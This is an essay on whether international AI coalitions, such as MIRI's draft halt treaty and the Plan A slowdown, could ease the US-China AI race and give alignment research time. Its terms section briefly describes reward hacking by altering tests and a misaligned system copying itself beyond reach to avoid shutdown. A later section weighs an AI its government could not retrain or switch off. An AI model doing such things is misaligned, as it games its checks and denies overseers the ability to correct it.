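# How international AI coalitions could slow the AI race and give alignment research more time

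## What the claim says and the terms it uses

An international AI coalition is a group of states that accept common rules on developing artificial intelligence and act together in dealing with members and outsiders. Proposals for such coalitions multiplied in 2025 and 2026. Many are based on the idea that states hurry because each expects its rivals to hurry. By this reasoning, rules that bind all of them would let each slow down without falling behind, and the time gained could go to alignment research, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend.

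A well-known version is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published in July 2026. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* summarizes it as a plan for the United States and China to regulate advanced AI jointly "so both countries can take the time they need" to become confident that their systems are safe. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the plan, explains that the deal has to be joint because, in the plan's scenario, American analysts insist that China would carry on if the United States slowed down alone. Also in July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop the tools for pacing AI, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

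### The five steps

Taken apart, the claim is a chain:

1. Rivalry between states makes them develop and deploy AI faster than they otherwise would.
2. A coalition can change what each state gains by racing and by holding back.
3. Facing those changed gains, states slow development and deployment.
4. The slower pace gives alignment research more useful time.
5. Developers apply what the research finds.

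Each step needs the result of the one before it, so a coalition can succeed at four of the five and still leave the world no safer. If each step has an 80% chance of succeeding, given that the earlier ones succeeded, the chance that all five succeed is about one in three. But a step can also succeed partly, and a coalition that gains two years has achieved something even if it hoped for ten.

If companies competing for customers set the pace of AI development, with little regard to what the US and Chinese governments do, an agreement that eased rivalry between those governments would leave the main cause of the race in place. The case for slowing down would then have to rest on ordinary regulation. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think it far from clear that the two countries are already racing. The section "Whether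 rivalry between states sets the pace" examines step 1.

Step 2 fails if nothing a coalition can offer or threaten outweighs the benefit of winning the race. The sections "Whether a coalition changes a state's best choice" and "Whether sharing technology and benefits can pay for restraint" examine this step. Step 3 can fail even if governments prefer restraint, because a member may cheat in secret, an outsider may keep racing, or too few states may sign. The sections "Whether members can check each other and contain outsiders" and "Whether governments will join" cover these cases.

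The danger at step 4 is that alignment research slows along with everything else. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes racing but sets out the objection that researchers may need highly capable systems, both to study and to use as assistants. The section "Whether slower progress gives alignment research useful time" assesses this objection. Step 5 can fail because safety measures such as tests and staged releases delay a project, so a developer under pressure may not use a good method. The section "Whether safety research would be used" covers this problem.

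Three sections before these tests set out what people want states to do: "The case for staying ahead instead of slowing down", "The case for a coalition led by the United States and China" and "The case for a coalition of middle powers". "What the evidence supports" recombines the steps.

### The terms

Racing means developing or deploying AI faster than one would choose if rivals were not doing the same, usually with less care for safety. By this definition, a government is racing if it drops a safety test because a rival might skip it, but not if it builds quickly because it wants better hospitals. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2024 recommendation that fits the definition closely. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project and "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence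 (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all economically relevant domains. A system that outdid the best human specialists at chip design, military planning, drug discovery and persuasion would qualify, but a program that beats everyone only at chess would not.

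Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what people meant it to pursue. Developers often train systems with reinforcement learning, in which a system earns a numerical reward for certain results, but the reward is only a stand-in for what they want. For example, a coding system that earns reward whenever its program passes a set of tests can raise its score by writing a correct program or by altering the tests. Rendall and colleagues add that many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training, so developers cannot tell from that behaviour which goal the system has acquired.

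Loss of control is an outcome in which people can no longer correct or stop advanced AI systems. This could happen, for example, if a misaligned system copies itself to computers outside its developer's reach before anyone shuts it down. The system wouldn't need malice to do this, because being switched off would interfere with almost any goal it might have. Rendall and colleagues argue that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely, so a race could make loss of control more likely. They expect a race to shorten the time for alignment work, divert money and staff from it, encourage secrecy, and make it harder for the two leading countries to cooperate on safety research.

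Compute is the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes on the subject for himself, points out that the supply of cutting-edge chips depends on a handful of firms with extremely expensive equipment, among them ASML and TSMC. Because compute is physical and scarce, a coalition that wants to limit AI development has something to count and inspect, which it would not have if it tried to limit ideas for better algorithms.

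A halt is an agreed stop to advances in AI capability until stated conditions are met. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US group that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, drafted an agreement for a halt in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would have the United States and China lead a group of states that caps the size of training runs and forbids dangerous research. People would keep access to today's safe AI applications.

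In a slowdown, AI development continues at an agreed slower pace. Plan A, for example, would delay superintelligence until 2040. A co-author told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that the last stretch of development should take perhaps a decade instead of a year.

The same policy can slow AI development or stop it, depending on how strict it is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a cap on the size of new training runs, which slows development if it is mild and stops it if it is severe. Carlsmith prefers a mixture, in which developers stop at each new level of capability until they meet a safety standard, then move to the next. How to use the extra time is a separate question, and Carlsmith warns that a regime that only imposes bans may also ban the alignment research it was meant to allow time for.

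### Three small games

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. This makes the equilibrium stable, but it may not be a good outcome, and the players may not reach it.

Roussel and colleagues explain the idea using the example of two friends who like different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Two states choosing a format for reporting AI accidents could be in the same position, where each prefers its own format but both gain from using the same one. In the table, the first number in each cell is State A's result and the second is State B's. Higher numbers are better.

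| | B uses A's format | B uses B's format |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses A's format** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **A uses B's format** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Both cells with a shared format are stable. If the two states use A's format, State B's payoff would fall from 2 to 1 if it switched to its own. The cell where each state keeps its own format is unstable, since either state could raise its payoff from 1 to 2 by adopting the other's format.

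The next two tables concern AI itself and follow the structure of a model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the US research institute RAND. Suppose that reaching AGI first is worth 12 to a state and coming second is worth 4. If both states make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first; a state that races alone has a three-in-four chance. If one or both states race, each state's payoff falls by 1 to reflect the added danger of catastrophe, because an uncontrolled system would threaten everybody.

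| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 8, 8 | 5, 9 |
| **A races** | 9, 5 | 7, 7 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B holds back, A gets 9 by racing and 8 by holding back. If B races, A gets 7 by racing and 5 by holding back. A does better by racing either way, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 7 each, although they would have got 8 each if both had held back. A promise to hold back does not help, because each side gains by breaking it. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), applied the term to AI companies, none of which can risk slowing down alone.

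Now raise the shared cost from 1 to 4 and leave everything else as it was.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 8, 8 | 2, 6 |
| **A races** | 6, 2 | 4, 4 |

If B holds back, A's payoff is 8 if it also holds back and 6 if it races. If B races, A's payoff is 4 if it also races and 2 if it holds back. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, which makes this a coordination game. Both states prefer mutual restraint, but either will race if it expects the other to.

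Carlsmith reaches the same structure using probabilities of extinction. In this example, a state puts the risk at 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival rushes, rushing looks sensible, because it lowers the risk and gives the state a better position if humanity survives. If the rival waits, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk, which few gains would justify. Carlsmith concludes that in such a game, the belief that "our opponents will never cooperate" can be self-fulfilling.

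States may disagree about how dangerous racing is, and the game they are in depends on what they believe. A government that thinks loss of control is a fantasy will race whatever others do and would not want a general slowdown, so neither table describes it. Carlsmith acknowledges this case. It is a serious problem for the whole claim, because coordination cannot help a state that sees no danger to avoid.

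### The security dilemma and how to widen the choices

A related idea from the study of arms races is the security dilemma, in which a state takes steps to protect itself, its rival sees them as a threat and responds, and both end up less secure. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account in 1978. The dilemma is worst when nobody can tell defensive capabilities from offensive ones. AI fits this description well, because a data centre that trains a model to find and repair weaknesses in a country's own networks could also train one to attack a neighbour's. Rendall and colleagues add that outsiders cannot count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles.

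Abraham and colleagues remark that such dilemmas "are often resolved by expanding the decision space", so that backing down becomes possible and attractive for everyone. They make the remark in passing and give no cases to support it, though they later mention nuclear arms control and the Biological Weapons Convention as examples of restraint between adversaries. The remark is still a useful guide to what a coalition might do. A state that can only race or fall behind will race, so a coalition would have to add other options. The proposals contain five main ways of doing so.

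The first is a share of the benefits. Coming second is less bad if members who hold back receive medicines, computing capacity or income from whoever develops advanced AI. In the prisoner's dilemma above, raising the value of second place from 4 to 10 gives each state 11 under mutual restraint and 10.5 for racing alone, so neither gains by racing if the other holds back. Mutual racing remains stable, however, so the dilemma has become a coordination game in which each state still has to trust the other.

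Protection from a winner also lowers the stakes, but for a different reason. A state may fear domination more than poverty, and a guarantee that the leader will not use its lead to coerce others makes losing survivable. Roussel and colleagues measure the stakes as the winner's advantage, on a scale from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything. They find that a lower value makes a stable halt more feasible. The guarantee is only as reliable as the leader's promise, which the leader would be making while its power might be growing very fast.

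Assurance changes what states expect their rivals to do. It can come from inspecting data centres or, more radically, from letting each side see nearly all of the other's AI research, as in Plan A. In the coordination game, this assurance can be enough to move both states from racing to restraint. In the prisoner's dilemma, it achieves nothing by itself, because a state gains by racing even when it is certain that its rival will hold back. Assurance must then be combined with penalties, which a coalition can impose only on violations it detects.

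Penalties for racing include trade sanctions, loss of access to chips and, at the extreme, attacks on data centres. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a penalty of 1.5 on any state that races removes the gain from racing alone, which then yields 7.5 compared with 8 for holding back together. But if both sides are racing, neither gains by stopping alone. A penalty of 3 makes holding back the better choice whatever the other side does. These calculations assume that the coalition carries out its threat, which would also do its members some harm, and that the target does not retaliate.

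Joint development goes furthest, because members would build advanced AI in one common project and no member could beat the others to it. A government could still run a secret programme, so the project would need inspections as well. Carlsmith worries that a successful joint project would concentrate control over the most powerful technology in very few hands.

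## The case for staying ahead instead of slowing down

Many writers on American security policy think an agreed slowdown, in which each state waits for the others, would be a mistake. They argue that the first state with superintelligence could dominate the rest, and that no treaty could remove the temptation to get there first. They want the democracies to build a lead and use the extra time to be careful.

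### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this case in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argues from military power, using the 1991 Gulf War as an example. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, yet a US-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because automated scientists might compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. In his view, the leader could even locate and destroy an opponent's nuclear submarines and mobile missile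 launchers.

Aschenbrenner also believed that China could catch up. China could already make chips good enough for AI, had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and could steal algorithms from poorly guarded American companies. An authoritarian government that won the race might rule forever, because its robot soldiers and police would not mutiny.

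Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a treaty "fanciful". Any government that fears superintelligence will also see that falling a few months behind could be permanent, so each side would suspect the other of preparing a secret dash, or "breakout". Nuclear arms control in the 1980s did not have this problem because the United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of warheads, and a crash programme to build more would not have disarmed the other side. When countries have very few weapons, or when technology is changing fast, a small secret programme can overwhelm everyone who kept the agreement.

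The alternative to slowing down is for an alliance of democracies to build a lead. With a lead of only two months, the United States would have no time to spare for safety. With two years, it could use part of the lead for safety, for example by pausing for six months at a critical point or moving a large share of its compute to alignment research. Once an American victory was certain, the United States would offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits of AI in return for accepting rules on safety and proliferation.

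Supporters of a coalition propose much the same inducements, so they and Aschenbrenner disagree mainly about when to offer them. His timing has a serious weakness, because the winner would make its promises just when the loser could no longer punish it for breaking them. A Chinese government that foresaw this might prefer to attack American data centres while it still could, and Aschenbrenner accepts that the incentives for a first strike would be tremendous.

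The political scientist James Fearon disputes the military premise in an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He argues that a nuclear state could disconnect its command systems from all networks, choose its moves at random or smuggle warheads into the attacker's cities, and that the attacker could never rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions. Even without AGI, such a state would remain too dangerous to invade. Fearon has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, but he suspects that nuclear weapons would then be among the lesser problems. If Fearon is right, coming second is much less dangerous than Aschenbrenner supposes, which would weaken the reasons for both racing and distrusting treaties.

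*Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply to the series, objects that talk of a contest for national survival helps create one. Carlsmith similarly warns that distrust of a rival can be self-fulfilling.

Since 2024, Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts have proved more accurate than his political ones. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds the predictions about computing and energy more convincing than those about political coalitions, and notes that the United States loosened its export controls although Aschenbrenner had expected tighter security. In December 2025, President Trump approved export licences for certain advanced chips. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) defended the decision by arguing that AI progress had plateaued, but advances in the following months disproved that claim.

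The US lead over China has stayed far below two years. In the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute said that observers used to put China about seven months behind. By April 2026, *Our AI Race with China* (Rosen, 2026) described how Chinese models were closing the gap, partly by taking American technology.

### Opposition to a ban

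A second objection to slowing down rests more on economics than on military strategy. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that development would be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported it. The same month, the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank that favours free markets, published a reply opposing the ban.

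The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, made a similar case in *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025). ITIF argues that the danger is speculative, that AI is already helping research on medicine, materials and climate, and that nations that restrict inquiry fall behind. It therefore recommends that governments monitor incidents and audit high-risk systems but leave the research itself alone.

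The idea of a ban has still spread. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported in September that Senator Sanders had announced a bill for a permanent ban and renewed his demand for a pause on advanced AI. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, described bills in both the United States and the United Kingdom. Also in September, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made commitments about slowing down, which experts assessed in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reported that by 1 December Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed legislation to slow advanced AI, and that critics complained it would still allow dangerous progress.

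AEI's writers no longer agree about slowing AI development. Pethokoukis (2026), in *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*, attributes the calls for a ban to an aversion to risk and disruption. Howell (2026), in *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?*, wants AI leaders to look for solutions within their own companies before they turn to politicians. But less than a year after the institute's reply, Hal Brands, who writes on foreign policy for AEI, argued in *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (September 2026) that if Washington is considering a pause or a slower pace, it must make a serious effort to secure the same restraint from China.

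Brands's condition also limits the economic objection. In *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation and Competitiveness* (2026), ITIF warned that an American ban would give China a strategic advantage without removing the underlying risks. This is a good argument against the United States stopping alone, but supporters of a coalition do not propose that.

### Pooling an allied lead

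An alliance of democracies has more resources than the United States alone. Advanced chips depend on firms such as TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and ASML in the Netherlands, so these countries and the United States can supply one another and refuse to supply China. Britain, home of Google DeepMind, adds talent. Sales to allies also help fund the next generation of models and make it harder for Chinese systems to become the standard abroad. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, urged a US House committee to spread American AI before "friends and allies are forced to choose Beijing's alternative" (Beall, 2025).

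According to the summary *AGI as National Security*, Aschenbrenner models such an alliance on the Quebec Agreement of 1943, under which Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb. The precedent should worry junior partners, because Congress ended most of the sharing in 1946, after the war was won and the bomb had been built.

In 2026 Forethought, a research nonprofit, advised middle powers on how to avoid a repeat. It expects American companies to build superintelligence, and illustrates the possible result with a future in which the United States produces 99% of the world's output. Until then, it argues, Washington needs its allies' help to beat China. It says they should give that help and in return insist on buying frontier AI on the same terms as American companies, with comparable access for their armed forces. Forethought does not think they could catch up by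 building their own frontier models.

It suggests several ways to enforce the bargain. Allies could host data centres in exchange for guaranteed access, buy large stakes in AI companies, and use AI so widely that cutting them off would be expensive for the sellers. They should also keep China available as an alternative supplier and be ready to send China their chips and chipmaking equipment if Washington shuts them out. Later they might demand kill switches on American data centres that would let them destroy the machines if the United States broke the agreement.

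If the allies fall behind anyway, Forethought proposes that they push for a slowdown and for superintelligence to be built to refuse any order to attack other countries or override their sovereignty. This would not restrict how rich the United States could become. But for the limit to be binding, the US government would have to be unable to retrain, replace or switch off the system, which amounts to permanently handing political and military power to an AI. Forethought concedes that Americans might find this insane. The limit would also be very hard to verify, because inspectors would have to judge whether any combination of people and other AI systems could overpower the AI that refuses such orders.

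The advice conflicts with the allied lead it is meant to support, because the allies get their bargaining power from the threat to supply China, and carrying out that threat would destroy the lead. According to Forethought, stronger middle powers could also make war more likely or intensify the race, and alerting them to superintelligence might make it arrive sooner. But middle powers could also press the United States and China to slow down, which is one reason to want them strong. Their bargaining power shrinks as the American lead grows, so Forethought urges them to start making demands early.

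### Whether a lead would buy safety

A lead gives alignment research more time only if the leading country uses it to slow down. If China is seven months behind and keeps its pace, an American pause of six months would leave a lead of one month. Few governments would risk that, especially if they were unsure how far their rival had progressed. But the lead may shrink by less, because Chinese developers have learned from American models through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. If they still depend on it, an American pause would slow them too.

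A larger difficulty is that a country's lead doesn't protect its companies from competing with one another. Suppose the United States is two years ahead of China, but three American companies are within two months of one another. None of them can pause for six months without falling behind the other two. Miles Brundage, in the RAND and Perry World House volume, points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies under which they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. By 2025, outside testers typically had between a few days and a few weeks to test a model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held a finished model back for many months. Brundage acknowledges that better testing procedures explain part of the change. Even so, American companies led the world throughout this period and did not use their lead to take more time before releasing models.

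Aschenbrenner's wider plan deals with this by bringing the leading companies into a single national project. A government with that much authority could order a pause. But the officials in charge would have won their budget by warning about China and would believe they were close to a decisive weapon, so stopping at that point would take unusual discipline.

The evidence so far is mixed on whether those in the lead will use it to slow down. When the US government approved chip exports in December 2025, it risked part of its lead for the sake of sales and gained no safety in return. But the company leaders' commitments and Amodei's proposed legislation suggest that some of those in the lead do want to use their position to slow down.

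### Whether speed could make states safer

The arguments above treat haste as a risk worth taking to beat China. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in the same volume that faster development could itself be good for stability. In Kreps's view, the long approach to AGI is the dangerous period, when governments know that something powerful is coming but cannot tell how far their rivals have got. The early nuclear age was similar. Between 1945 and 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions, and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

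A faster transition would shorten that period. AGI might then help prevent crises, for instance by forecasting how a rival would interpret a blockade or how much harm sanctions would do at home. Kreps imagines governments and companies running separate simulation systems but sharing methods for testing them. Two rivals whose systems gave similar forecasts would be less likely to misread each other.

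Kreps bases the argument on the assumptions that AGI is 15 to 30 years away and that governments can follow one another's progress through published tests, signs of compute use and similar disclosures. Kreps admits that disclosure involves a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that stays secretive gains an advantage over one that opens up.

Brundage's essay takes the opposite side and predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Progress up to late 2026 has been much closer to this forecast than to Kreps's. Brundage fears four kinds of crisis. Automated systems on both sides could react to each other so quickly that serious fighting begins before any leader understands what is happening, which is called a "flash war". A state might also attack a rival's AI programme before it matures, a small group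 might use AI to make a biological weapon or launch a devastating cyberattack, or developers might lose control of a system. Hotlines and arms control took years to develop in the Cold War, and rapid progress in AI leaves less time to develop something similar.

Brundage has the stronger argument. Kreps would reduce uncertainty with tools such as compute tracking, hardware audits and measurements of energy use, and Brundage wants similar checks. These checks would inform governments just as well if development were slow. Without them, a faster race would shorten the uncertain period, but more would change in each month of it. The volume's editors add that competitive pressure might make transparency less likely. If so, racing would undermine the transparency that Kreps's argument depends on.

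### Riding out the transition

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) regard an all-out race as a serious danger to the United States, but they do not propose limiting the pace of AI. Their strategy would make the American AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against an adversary's fast-changing military uses of AI. It aims to avoid disaster whatever course the technology takes and to keep as many options open as possible.

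Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* describes a closely related plan in more detail. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, in contrast to proposals that rely on threats of sabotage. Washington would improve its intelligence on foreign AI and invest enough to avoid falling far behind. Most of the effort would go into resilience, such as dispersed data centres, stronger cybersecurity, protected power grids and disaster recovery plans. Mazarr compares this with the Cold War, when neither side had reason to launch a surprise attack because the other could still retaliate.

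Both plans can reduce the winner's advantage without a treaty. A state that expects to withstand whatever a rival builds has less reason to race, and it can start preparing without trusting anyone. Resilience could therefore help a later coalition. It does much less for alignment, because a well-defended power grid gives researchers no extra time before the first dangerous system appears. Mazarr includes work on alignment and control, but also expects the United States to keep up with its rivals.

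Mazarr's plan also assumes that superintelligence will arrive in many small, uneven steps, and that it will take years to turn discoveries into factories and weapons. If automated AI research produced a sudden jump instead, defences built for gradual change could be out of date before they were finished.

### What would change the camp's mind

Better verification would matter most to those who fear breakout. Beall told the House committee that the superintelligence race cannot be won, "only survived", and that if suitable verification were possible, "then maybe there could be a deal". Aschenbrenner's argument implies a more exact test: verification is adequate only if inspectors discover a secret programme early enough for others to stop it. If such a programme needs six months to gain a decisive lead and inspectors find it after four, the other members have two months to act. If inspectors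 take longer than six months, the agreement has already failed. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject the whole approach in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*.

Others might change their minds if early leads turned out to be temporary. In a RAND policy exercise described in *Infinite Potential*, participants' views on the first-mover advantage affected how seriously they considered measures that could unsettle relations with China. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) offers a framework for telling temporary leads from those that reinforce themselves. Chinese developers have followed American ones quickly, which suggests that leads fade, but these cases all predate superintelligence, and Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to break the pattern. Sceptics such as ITIF would need evidence of the danger itself, which the incident monitoring and audits they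 recommend could supply.

By the reasoning of Aschenbrenner's followers, if the American lead shrank to two months, it would leave no margin for safety, and staying ahead would no longer protect anyone. They also believe that arms control is least stable when the race is close. Together, these beliefs favour negotiating while the United States still has a lead to bargain with. Aschenbrenner would have the United States wait until victory was certain before making China an offer, so it might never make one.

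## The case for a coalition led by the United States and China

The United States and China could negotiate while either could still win the AI race, instead of waiting for one to win. Two American research groups have worked out in detail what the two countries might agree on. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants them to halt the advance of AI, while the AI Futures Project wants them to slow it down. Both groups think one country would achieve little by stopping alone. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which contains MIRI's draft treaty, the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. If both countries paused but let everyone else continue, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

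In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the AI Futures Project's plan, gives another reason for a joint deal. He argues that rules mild enough to preserve a lead of a few months over China could address only a small part of the problem, while rules that China also accepts can be much stricter.

### A halt: MIRI's draft treaty

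Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who drafted the treaty, believe that AI developers are not on track to solve alignment before someone builds superintelligence. Many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%, and the drafters consider even that unacceptable. The treaty therefore bans superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody knows how much more progress it would take to build such a system, the treaty also bans the steps towards it.

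The most important of these steps is large-scale training. The treaty measures a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single arithmetical steps such as multiplying two numbers. It sets these limits:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Free of approval and monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Only with inspectors' approval |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
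| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |

Sixteen H100s, powerful AI chips made by Nvidia, cost about $500,000 in 2025. Together they would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴. A data centre with 100,000 of them would pass that limit in under three hours. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as many operations as the limit allows. By then, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. People could go on using these models, but the limit on further training would stop anyone from improving them much.

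Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They set the limits low to leave a margin for error.

A developer that wants to train a model in the middle band must submit its code and an estimate of the computation required, and let officials examine its data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. The developer may use only techniques from an approved list, and officials can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

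#### Chips

Under the treaty, any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s has to be in a facility that the coalition knows about and can inspect. Owners keep their chips, and the largest data centres stay where they are, but small clusters may have to move. The treaty allows 120 days for this, although according to one of its appendices, the search for clusters of 16 to 100 chips is expected to take two years. The delay matters less than it seems, because a few very large sites hold most of the world's AI chips and would come under inspection on the first day.

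Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre and check whether the chips there were running existing models, which would be allowed, or training new ones. Connecting the chips with slow cables would be a simple way to help, because training needs far more communication between chips than running a finished model does. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

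#### Research

Better algorithms would gradually make any limit on hardware ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 10²² in four years, which 16 chips could perform in nine days. Single discoveries can also bring sudden jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, matched about two years of ordinary progress.

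The treaty therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on better AI chips and on ways of spreading a training run across many small sites. Each member has an agency that punishes violations, and American and Chinese officials interview researchers who used to work in the restricted fields. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, so governments could keep track of many of them. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea and say they are not excited about it.

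Much AI work could continue under the treaty, which permits and encourages systems for particular tasks, such as diagnosing disease, discovering drugs, modelling the climate or driving cars. Officials can also exempt safe projects from the limits, including safety tests that need more than 10²⁴ operations.

#### Decisions and enforcement

An Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, governs the coalition and can act only if both countries agree. Under the council, a technical body manages inspections and updates the rules. In an emergency, its director can tighten the limits immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. The council must also agree to every surprise inspection of a suspected site, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. The treaty partly compensates for this by having each country run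 its own intelligence effort to check on the other.

The coalition would first give other countries an incentive to join by allowing only members to own or make the chips that matter for advanced AI. It would normally refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to anyone else. A country that tried to build superintelligence anyway would face sanctions, frozen assets and visa bans, and the members could appeal to the UN Security Council.

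If all this failed, members could take what the treaty calls protective actions. They could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The treaty allows such force only when it is necessary and proportionate, and rules out annexing territory or overthrowing a government. The attacker must explain publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop. The other members promise not to retaliate.

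The same measures apply to a member that cheats. Scher and colleagues state the threat openly because they think deterrence works better when everyone knows what would trigger an attack. Their precedents include the American bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Neither country had nuclear weapons, so these cases are a poor guide to what would happen if China or the United States broke the treaty.

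Leaving the coalition would be hard. A departing member would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, surrender or disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. It could still face protective actions afterward if it resumed dangerous work. Scher and colleagues found no ready precedent for such strict exit terms.

#### Adoption and ending

Governments are not ready to sign such a treaty, so Scher and colleagues sketch a path in six stages, which they call hypothetical:

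1. The American and Chinese leaders make a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.
2. They set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential reports on their most important AI systems each year, and warn each other before large training runs.
3. They negotiate the limits and test ways of checking them.
4. The treaty comes into force and other countries join.
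5. The world uses the time to work on alignment and on problems such as unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power.
6. Developers build superintelligence using what researchers have found.

The treaty has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest that the halt might end once alignment researchers have a multi-year record of solving the problems they take on, and experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to build the system. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause could reduce the danger substantially but might be too short, so they designed the treaty to last for decades if necessary.

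### Why MIRI compares the treaty to a wartime alliance

To explain why two rivals might accept all this, MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) gives examples of enemies who joined forces against something worse. Athens and Sparta suspended their rivalry to fight Persia. China's Nationalists and Communists interrupted a civil war to resist Japan. Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, welcomed the Soviet Union as an ally as soon as Germany invaded it. MIRI thinks superintelligence is at least as serious a threat as the Nazis were, and that governments would therefore put their quarrels aside too if they understood it.

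The comparison also explains why the treaty includes force. Unlike NATO, which exists to deter attacks, a wartime coalition sets out to defeat an enemy. MIRI expects some governments and companies to believe they can win the race and control the result. Threats may not deter people who expect unlimited wealth and power, so the coalition has to make success impossible for them. This could be expensive, but countries have paid enormous sums to survive before. At its peak, the Second World War cost the United States more than 40% of its annual output.

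MIRI finds nuclear non-proliferation a less helpful comparison than a wartime alliance. The main nuclear treaty lets five powers keep their weapons and tries to stop everyone else from getting them. The proposed halt would bind the strongest countries first, because superintelligence would be dangerous in anybody's hands. Members of an alliance also plan for what follows the emergency, as the Allies did when they designed a new financial system at Bretton Woods before World War II ended.

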